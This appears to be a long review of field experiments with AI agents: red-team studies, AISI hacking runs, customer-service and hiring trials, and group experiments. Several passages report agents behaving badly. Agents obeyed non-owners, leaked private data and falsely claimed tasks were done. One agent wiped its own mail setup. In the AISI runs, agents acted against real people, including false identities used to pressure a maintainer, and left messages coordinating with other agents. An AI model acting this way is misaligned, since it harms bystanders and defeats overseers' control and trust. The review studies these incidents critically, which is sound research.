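*Agents of Chaos* studied what could go wrong with AI agents by inviting people to cause trouble. In February 2026 the team set up six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with storage, and could run commands and use email and Discord, a chat platform. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to break them. The team kept the chats, the session logs and the agents' memory files.

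It reports eleven main cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and used computing resources without limit. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after several rounds of confirmation it wiped its local email set-up instead and lost access to its own mail.

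The organisers removed restrictions that OpenClaw applies by default and gave several users access to the same agent, against OpenClaw's advice. They acknowledge this, and that people started most of the agents' actions. As with any ad libitum sample, the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often, because the participants looked for failures and the team selected the cases afterwards.

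The agents rarely used their timers to work unprompted and kept asking for instructions, even when told to act on their own. This finding is less dramatic but may be more useful to people who deploy agents. The instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right, because at first an agent kept replying to emails it had already answered.

### What ten runs out of 122 support

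The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

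Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval (the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count) would be about 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts. The rate differs greatly between models, as the table below shows using the same method.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval if runs are independent |
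|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on the mix of models. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the figure would have been about 21%.

The runs were probably not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. Runs that influence each other or share a cause contain less information than the same number of independent runs. If the 122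 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

Even a wider interval wouldn't describe agents in ordinary use, because AISI ran them under conditions that the public doesn't get. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it doesn't yet know when, or whether, they understood that their targets were real. The runs do show that more than one agent did this without anyone asking it to deceive people. That may be enough reason for a safety institute to change its procedures, as AISI has done.

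### People who never agreed to take part

Anthropic's staff chose to buy from Claudius, and the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* volunteered. The software maintainer in the AISI incident and the people who received AI Village's emails had not agreed to take part.

Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received his email on Christmas Day and responded furiously in public. According to AI Digest, the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, wrote back "Stop." Willison cites an earlier post by the organisers reporting that the village's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or invented details, and most went to made-up addresses.

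Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, added this to their prompt, and then ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub too. Binksmith thought that little of anyone's time had been wasted, but conceded that the change should have come sooner. He said the agents had email because the organisers wanted to see whether they could do things like run a shop or organise an event, which requires contacting people.

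Willison objects that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, even if every email had been accurate and charming. This seems right for first contact. Human review would have slowed the agents down, but the organisers could still have studied whom the agents chose to write to and what they wrote from their drafts. The study would lose only the replies, and it can collect those from people who agree beforehand to hear from an agent. Volunteers are likely to be more patient than strangers, so their replies will overstate how well strangers would receive the agent.

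An instruction not to email people is a weak limit on its own. Willison points out that an agent with a computer and a browser could register a new email account even if the organisers closed its old one. Anthropic's first shop had a firmer limit because its email tool couldn't reach the outside world. If an agent needs some outside contact, the researcher can restrict it to approved addresses and sites, and cap the number of messages to limit how many people a mistake reaches.

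Disclosure helps people decide how to respond, but it isn't consent. The email to Pike stated that it came from an AI system and warned that conversations were published by default, which would include any complaint sent in reply. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which was not involved in the experiment. A better notice would name the organisation responsible, give the address of a person there and offer a way to refuse further messages. It would also be better for researchers to publish replies only with permission. Experiments that don't tell people they are dealing with an agent need much stronger justification.

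Researchers should settle the conditions for stopping before the agents send their first message. It is reasonable to pause every agent that can contact strangers after a single complaint from someone outside the study, because another agent may be about to send the same email. Someone also has to monitor the agents as they run. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alarm came from general network security rather than from anyone monitoring the test. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had approached. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

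## Randomised field experiments

Anthropic changed so many things about its office shop over the same months that nobody could tell which changes had helped. A randomised field experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group of people or chats and leaving the other group unchanged. Apart from that change, the groups differ only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

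Effects measured in the field are often smaller than those measured in the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI at work, reports productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The studies didn't all use the same tasks, so the setting may explain only part of the gap.

### Choosing the comparison

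Comparing the furniture shop's agent with the old menu of buttons shows only whether the agent is better than having nobody to talk to. If the shop is thinking of replacing staff, it has to randomly assign each chat to the agent or a person. If it is choosing between two models, it needs two agents with the same instructions, memory and tools, so that only the model differs. This last comparison doesn't show whether the better model is also better than staff or the menu.

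### Choosing the unit, the outcome and the period

The shop could randomise chats, customers or staff. Randomising chats gives the most units, but a customer who writes twice may get the agent once and a person once, and if that customer never buys again, the shop can't tell which one was responsible. Randomising customers solves this. But if staff also supervise the agent, the time it saves them may improve their other chats, including those in the comparison group. To limit this interference, the shop could randomise staff, which keeps all of one person's chats in the same group.

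The researcher should choose one main outcome in advance, as close as possible to what the shop cares about. Measures of output can mislead. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that individual gains from AI persisted in a panel of 22,000 developers, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

The experiment has to run long enough for slow outcomes, such as returned sofas, to appear and for the novelty to wear off. Recording outcomes for a few weeks before anyone has the agent also helps, because the researcher can then subtract differences that already existed between the groups. The model version should stay fixed throughout.

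### How many chats it takes

Suppose 3.0% of the shop's chats lead to a formal complaint about the service, and the shop wants to know if the agent raises this to 3.3% (invented rates). The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of chats needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

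where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0319) ÷ 0.003², or about 53,200. A standard correction for the fact that complaints come in whole numbers raises it to about 54,000. At 300 chats a week, the shop would need almost seven years to fill both groups. It would do better to choose a more common outcome. In three months it could detect a change of about four percentage points in a resolution rate of around 70%.

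If the shop randomises workers, it needs more chats, because chats handled by the same person tend to turn out alike. With 50 chats per worker and a correlation of 0.02 between one worker's chats (again invented), the design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow, is

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

This raises the required sample from 54,000 chats per group to about 107,000, or about 2,140 workers. With this correlation, an experiment with fewer than about 1,080 workers per group would never reach 80% power, however many chats each worker handled. Using records from before the experiment to adjust for lasting differences between workers can lower that minimum.

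### Registering the analysis and checking the groups

Before any results come in, the researcher should record the comparison, main outcome, exclusions and statistical test in a public registry, so that a dated plan shows which outcome they meant to test. If a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes of an agent that has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰).

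Jabarian and Henkel's *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), the analysis plan for an experiment on AI job interviewers, is a reasonable model. It lists the groups, outcomes and tests, and states that the number of applications could be well above or below the expected 27,000, depending on the firm's needs. The outcomes include whether new employees stay in the job, but the plan doesn't specify over what period. Jabarian and Henkel's registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), shows that they uploaded a corrected plan on 25 March, more than two weeks after the experiment began. A late correction is not suspicious in itself, and the registry lists both versions with their dates.

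Before analysing the results, the researcher compares the size of each group with the plan, and compares the groups on characteristics recorded before assignment. The researcher then checks compliance, meaning how many people received what they were randomly assigned, and finally drop-out. If outcomes are missing for 2% of one group and 15% of the other, the remaining people may no longer be comparable.

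### Being assigned an agent and using one

Not everyone who is offered an agent will use it. In the invented example below, the shop assigns 1,000 chats to the agent and 1,000 to staff. Of the customers assigned to the agent, 200 immediately ask for a person and get one.

| Resolved chats (invented) | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to staff | 740 of 1,000 | 74% |
| Assigned to the agent | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
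| – stayed with the agent | 580 of 800 | 72.5% |
| – asked for a person | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The effect of being assigned the agent, called the intention-to-treat effect, is 70% − 74% = −4 percentage points. The shop needs this figure to decide whether to deploy the agent, because customers will keep asking for a human.

It is tempting to compare the 800 customers who stayed with the whole staff group, which gives −1.5 points. But the customers who left had harder complaints, and the staff group still contains customers like them. The effect of using the agent, for those who would use it, is instead

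effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ share who used it = −4 ÷ 0.8 = −5 points

The division is valid only if assignment had no effect on the people who didn't use the agent. If having to ask for a person had annoyed those 200 customers and made them give up sooner, part of the −4 would have come from them.

### Alibaba's customer service agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran on its Taobao marketplace. One of the five authors works for Alibaba. The agent dates from May 2024 and the experiment from August 2024, so the results are poor evidence of how well a current agent would do the job.

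The company used employee IDs to randomly assign 647 customer service workers, 302 to work with the agent and 345 to work without it. They handled 680,676 chats in August. Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks, when the groups showed no systematic differences on 14 characteristics. From 15 to 31 August, the agent answered the treated workers' *eligible* chats, those about standard problems, while the workers supervised and could take over. Only 5.8% of chats were eligible, and treated workers handled the rest themselves. Control workers handled all their own chats, but these were also labelled as eligible or not, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat across the two groups.

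The estimates come from comparing how treated workers' results changed after 15 August with how control workers' results changed.

| Effect of having the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Customers returning with the same issue within a week, in percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |

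Customers clearly liked the eligible chats less, although they rated only 17% of all chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made little difference to whether problems got solved, which is too confident for eligible chats. The 95% interval for the change in returning customers runs from slightly below zero to about 5 points, and the estimated increase became significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

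A person also took over in 65% of the chats that the agent started. The experiment therefore compares workers to a supervised agent, and can't show what the agent would do alone.

The other chats improved even though the agent was not involved in them. Treated workers switched away from these chats less often, which suggests that they used the time the agent saved to concentrate. Pay may have encouraged this. Alibaba paid a quality bonus for the other chats, but the paper describes payment for eligible chats as depending only on their number. A company that paid the same bonus for every chat might see a smaller improvement.

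Wang and colleagues also looked at why people took over. Ratings were 0.93 points lower when an algorithm had called in the worker because the customer seemed frustrated, but barely changed when it had detected a technical problem. They suggest that workers who step in late find the chat hard to rescue and put in less effort. This is plausible, but the low ratings could partly reflect how the chats were selected. Frustration wasn't randomly assigned, and although the researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one from the control group, many of the matched customers may never have been frustrated.

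The percentages for duration also need care because they are changes in the logarithm of duration, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. For chats that the agent finished without help, the paper reports a 64.6% fall in duration, but the correct figure is about 48%. The 16.8% in the table should be about 15.5%.

### Two models in the same scaffold

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes an experiment on 100 websites that sell things like furniture, hotel rooms and language courses. From 1 May to 30 September 2026, the experiment randomly assigned each of 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent running on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's human chat staff. Returning visitors stayed in the same group.

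Both agents used the same scaffold, with the same basic instructions, chat window, greeting, tools, product data, time limit and output filter. Apart from the model, the only difference was that the GPT-5.2 agent also received some advice on selling from a professional trainer, which Tannenbaum added to make the comparison fair. A difference in sales should therefore come from the models or the advice. The advice may well have helped, but we can't be sure without a GPT-5.2 group that didn't receive it.

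The shared scaffold also makes it fair to compare only the visitors who started a chat. Such a comparison is normally misleading, as in the shop example, because different agents may attract different people. Here visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything, so the model couldn't affect who started a chat. About 8.1% of visitors in each group started one.

According to Tannenbaum, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who started a chat, 21.6% more became customers or sales leads with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Javo did about as well as human staff (11.26% against 11.20%), but this comparison is less reliable because people may decide differently whether to write to an AI or to a person.

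Tannenbaum, the only author, founded and runs the company that sells Javo. He discloses this, and claims no independent statistical review or study registration, although an appendix refers to a "registered plan". Readers therefore have to rely on the figures themselves, and some of them are odd:

- **Group sizes.** The two agents were supposed to get equal numbers of visitors. The reported chat counts and rates imply about 5.6 million for Javo and 5.7 million for GPT-5.2. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7,000. The paper's checks looked at each site separately, and a small imbalance on every site could have passed them.
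- **Revenue.** Javo is said to earn 16.9% more per visitor than GPT-5.2, which far exceeds the 1–4% that Tannenbaum expected. Since the groups were identical until the first message, the whole gap has to come from the 8% who wrote one. Unless Javo's customers also placed larger orders, that 8% would have to account for nearly 80% of all revenue.
- **The missing comparison.** If Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 earned roughly 6% less than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94). A bad sales agent could drive customers away, but none of the paper's studies tests this.

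Revenue was also meant to exclude refunds made up to 30 October, a date after the paper appeared. The design is worth copying, but someone with no stake in the product should confirm the results.

The paper also divides the 10.0% by the share of visitors who chatted, which gives 123.9%, and rightly warns that this isn't a causal effect among those visitors. The calculation assumes that people who start chats would otherwise have spent no more than the average visitor, but they were probably keener to buy from the start.

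### AI job interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI. A human recruiter made the hiring decision in every group.

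| Share of all assigned applications | AI interviewer (40,103) | Human interviewer (13,557) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the agent to do only as well as they did, or worse. Jabarian and Henkel think it did better because it covered more topics and so gave recruiters more useful information. But recruiters assessed their own interviews in one group and the agent's in the other, and they may be more generous towards applicants they haven't interviewed. The retention figures are some evidence that standards didn't fall, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the workers hired were no less productive.

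In the AI group, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. The table correctly counts these applicants in the group they were assigned to. Dividing the 1.03-point rise in offers by the remaining 88% would not give the effect of completing an AI interview, because an applicant who hung up may have lost an offer they would have received after a human interview.

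In the choice group, where applicants could pick the AI or a person, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a person. A firm that compared these volunteers with the other applicants, instead of assigning applicants at random, would have underestimated its agent.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian discloses that he took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study.

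### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's first study of programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), randomised whether 16 experienced developers could use AI for each task. The developers listed the tasks themselves, choosing work they wanted to do on their own software projects. With early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

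METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). *Vibe Coding* describes the returning group's result as essentially unchanged, contrary to METR's figures. But METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI now helps.

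The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. As an invented example, suppose half of a developer's tasks take four hours with or without AI, while the other half take ten hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the average time per task from seven hours to three, but the experiment will find no effect if the developer submits only the first kind.

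The developer holds back the tasks before randomisation, so both groups lose the same kind of work, and a balance check between the groups would not reveal the loss. The comparison is still fair, but only for the tasks that remain.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

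METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, though it can't say by how much. Most of these problems would lower the estimates. Some developers report very large gains, but METR's first study found such reports unreliable. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which the researchers set the tasks. Developers could not hold back tasks that the researchers set, but those tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer of the keenest AI users would agree to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect.

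## Experiments on people and agents in groups

The applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment heard at the start of the call that their interviewer was an AI. If they answered differently, the cause could have been the agent's questions or knowing that they were talking to a machine, and the experiment can't separate the two. Social psychologists separate such effects by putting people in small groups whose membership they control, giving different people different information about who else is there, and sometimes adding a confederate, who poses as an ordinary participant but follows the researcher's script. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, the confederates would all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and Asch counted how often the one real subject went along with them.

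An AI agent can be the confederate, the subject or just an idea that people react to. Suppose the furniture shop recruits volunteers to test its chat. If the researcher scripts the agent to refuse every first request and measures how the volunteers respond, the agent is a confederate. If actors playing customers follow a script and the researcher measures the agent's refunds, the agent is the subject. The researcher could also show everyone the same reply and tell half of them that a person wrote it, which tests only how people react to the idea of an agent.

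Researchers used software confederates before language models existed. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) added artificial players that gave either everything or nothing to a shared fund. Unlike a simple program, a language model doesn't repeat its script exactly, so the researcher has to check the transcripts to see whether it did what the script required.

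### Noisy bots in a colouring game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 online players a puzzle. Each player occupied one position in a network and could choose green, orange or purple at any time, but saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two linked players had the same colour, and the faster it did so, the more everyone earned.

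Groups often got stuck. Two linked players might still have the same colour even though every player already had the colour least common among their neighbours, so nobody could improve matters alone. Someone then had to choose a worse colour for a while so that others could make progress.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three of the people without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the rarest colour among its neighbours if it didn't already have it. The researchers varied how often the bots ignored this rule and picked a colour at random (never, 10% or 30% of the time), and whether they had the most connected, least connected or random positions. They ran 20 sessions of each combination, 30 with people only and 20 in which three positions had fixed colours taken from a known solution. A total of 4,000 people took part in the 230 sessions.

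| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 12 of 20 solved, 171 s | 17 of 20, 103 s | 10 of 20, 298 s |
| Random | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269 s | 10 of 20, 297 s |
| Least connected | 10 of 20, 267 s | 13 of 20, 159 s | 14 of 20, 71 s |

Groups of people alone solved 20 of 30 puzzles (67%), with a median time of 232 seconds. The medians count unsolved sessions as 300 seconds. Of the groups with bots, only those with slightly noisy bots in central positions did significantly better (*P* = 0.015), with a median time 55.6% shorter. They did about as well as groups with fixed colours, an approach that required knowing a solution in advance.

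Most of the evidence for a benefit comes from the times. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 17 of 20 and 20 of 30 about one time in five. This was also the best of nine combinations, so a repeat would probably find a smaller benefit. Very noisy bots at the edge of the network had the lowest median in the table, 71 seconds, but six of those 20 sessions ran out of time and the improvement wasn't significant.

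The bots also changed how people played. When bots with 10% noise were in the centre of the network, the best-connected people took more risks with clashing colours and people at the edge took fewer. Even people with no link to a bot got stuck less. But people were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier, so a researcher choosing bots by satisfaction ratings would have picked the wrong ones.

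Although 4,000 people took part, the main comparison has 50 observations, one per session, because players in the same session affect one another. Nobody could join twice, which helped prevent spillover between groups.

Shirado and Christakis later used simple bots to influence who was connected to whom (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 2020). Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game.

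### Groups that include language models

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can talk, unlike the bots described above, none of which were language models. Over 40 rounds, 24 players in random pairs described the same abstract shape, and after each round they saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers measured how alike all 24 descriptions were at the end.

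In the group without agents, the similarity was 0.695. It was 8% higher when agents made up 12.5% of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third and 14.5% lower when they made up half. At 75% agents, it rose to 0.725. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large majority shifts the group's wording towards that of the agents.

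Judging by the numbers of people and agents in the paper, each of these percentages comes from a single group of 24, and one group is too few. In Shirado and Christakis's human-only sessions, the fastest group finished in 8.9 seconds and ten groups never finished, so with one session per condition the result would have been largely luck. Chen and colleagues report very small *P* values, but their tests treat members of a group as independent observations, even though the point of the game is that they influence one another.

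The recovery at 75% is also partly an artefact of the measure. In a group with 18 agents and six people, 55% of all pairs consist of two agents, and the agents' descriptions were already much alike before the game began. In every group where agents made up at least a third of the members, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than agents moved towards the people's, which is better evidence of influence. The group with 12.5% agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 75% agents on words like "triangle" and "square".

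An all-agent group would have shown what the agents settle on by themselves. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) includes such a group, along with an all-human group and one with equal numbers of people and agents.

### Who asked for the cheating?

When an agent does something dishonest on a person's behalf, the person may have asked for it or the agent may have been too willing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could gain by lying.

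In the first study, about 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, about 75% requested honesty when they wrote a rule for each roll, about 50% when they picked example data to train the program, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make it easier to cheat without feeling dishonest. The dial exaggerates the contrast because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have counted as honest if everyone had set it at random. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

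In a study of compliance, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and GPT-4 acted as the machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no detectable difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. Because the instructions were written in advance, any difference in compliance came from the agents. The researchers also gave each kind of agent some instructions meant for the other, without telling them, and the results were similar.

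Given requests for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax, even though they lost money by refusing. The effect on the total amount of cheating is

share of reports that are fully dishonest = share of people who ask × share of agents who comply

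Of the 390 people, 55 asked the machine for full cheating, or about 14 in every 100. With 98% compliance, nearly all 14 would get it, compared with about four to six if the agents were human.

On the tax task, the models complied about 60% of the time. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may comply at different rates, but the same design would work with any agent.

### Separating the words from the label

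Chen and colleagues also asked people to guess which partners had been AI. In groups where up to half the members were agents, people were less willing to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI. But stilted wording might make people suspect an AI and also dislike the description. To test whether the belief itself matters, researchers have to assign it by pairing each real source of a text with each stated source. In the invented example below, four randomly assigned groups read a charity appeal.

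| Mean donation in euros (invented) | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 12 | 8 |
| Human text | 10 | 6 |

text effect = (12 + 8) ÷ 2 − (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = +2

AI label effect = (8 + 6) ÷ 2 − (12 + 10) ÷ 2 = −4

The AI writes better appeals than the person, but labelling an appeal as AI-written lowers donations by more than the better text raises them. A charity that compared only honestly labelled appeals would get €8 for the AI's and €10 for the person's, and might wrongly conclude that the AI writes worse appeals. The €2 loss is still the right figure for deciding whether to use the AI openly. Here the label lowers donations by €4 with either text. If the reduction depended on the text, the researcher would have to report the two label effects separately.

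Shirado and Christakis ran a small test of the effect of labeling alone. Another 340 people played on the same 20 networks with the best bots, this time labeled as bots. The solution time was 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were unlabeled, according to the paper's supplementary information. The difference wasn't significant (*P* = 0.435), and they conclude that the bots helped just as much when people knew about them. But with 20 sessions in each condition, the label could still have slowed the groups considerably.

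Showing that a label makes little difference requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen size. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used one in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, where three people and a rule-based bot repeatedly decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared fund. The researchers labelled the bot human or AI and, separately, programmed it to give everything, give nothing or match the group's previous average. Any effect of the label on people's contributions was smaller than 5 tokens.

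The result may be less precise than it looks, because Mutzner and colleagues count about 40 people in each of the six conditions as independent observations. These people were in groups of three and had reacted to one another for ten rounds, so there were only about 13 groups per condition. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had given. Mutzner and colleagues recognise this as a likely reason the label didn't matter. The label may matter more with a single partner. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* describes an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less after hearing that they were playing with an agent.

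A label works only if people believe it. In the study by Mutzner and colleagues, 18.6% of participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Leaving them out didn't change the findings, but it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, because the label may affect who doubts it.

### A chatbot with a human body

In 2015 Corti and Gillespie introduced the echoborg, a person who secretly receives a chatbot's words and speaks them aloud as they arrive. Their paper, *A truly human interface*, compares this with ordinary text chat. The chatbot seemed more human-like when a person spoke its words, but it was no better at passing as a person in a Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a human. When a person wrote the words, having someone else speak them made no difference to how human they seemed.

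People who weren't looking for a machine were easier to fool. In *The Body That Speaks*, they talked to an echoborg face to face for ten minutes without realising that a program was choosing the speaker's words. They noticed that something was wrong, but tended to think the speaker was acting or had a condition such as social anxiety. The chatbot was usually Cleverbot, which was much less fluent than current language models, so a modern echoborg would probably seem less strange.

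An echoborg's human speaker also adds a voice, a face and timing, so comparing an echoborg with a text chat measures the effect of these together with the effect of believing that the partner is human. To isolate the effect of the belief, a researcher could use an echoborg in every conversation and tell half the participants where the words come from.

### Raising real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with professional fundraisers. Participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. A control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

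| Compared with the control group | Extra donation, in pence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers (1,019 people) | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI (1,528 people) | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |

The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' own effect is uncertain, so that ratio is too. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

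The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that identify themselves, and in the invented example above, whether the agent identified itself determined whether it won or lost. The AI also differed from the canvassers in several ways at once, including its speed, the length of its messages and the instructions the researchers gave it on how to persuade.

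An earlier experiment in the same paper, on political opinions, changed some of these features. The AI had a lead of 4.1 percentage points over coached elite competitive debaters, but the lead disappeared (0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6) when the AI had to write about as slowly and briefly as a human debater. Under these limits it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the researchers think this difference explains most of its original advantage. The limits also made the AI seem more human, so the amount of information was not the only thing that changed.

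### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers experimented on Reddit users without their consent. They ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots made over a thousand comments. Some bots claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

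The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators objected that people hadn't come to the forum to debate with AI or be experimented on, and pointed out that OpenAI had used the forum's data for research without experimenting on its users. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen.

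The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and Reddit said it was considering legal action. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, notes that the lead researcher received a formal warning.

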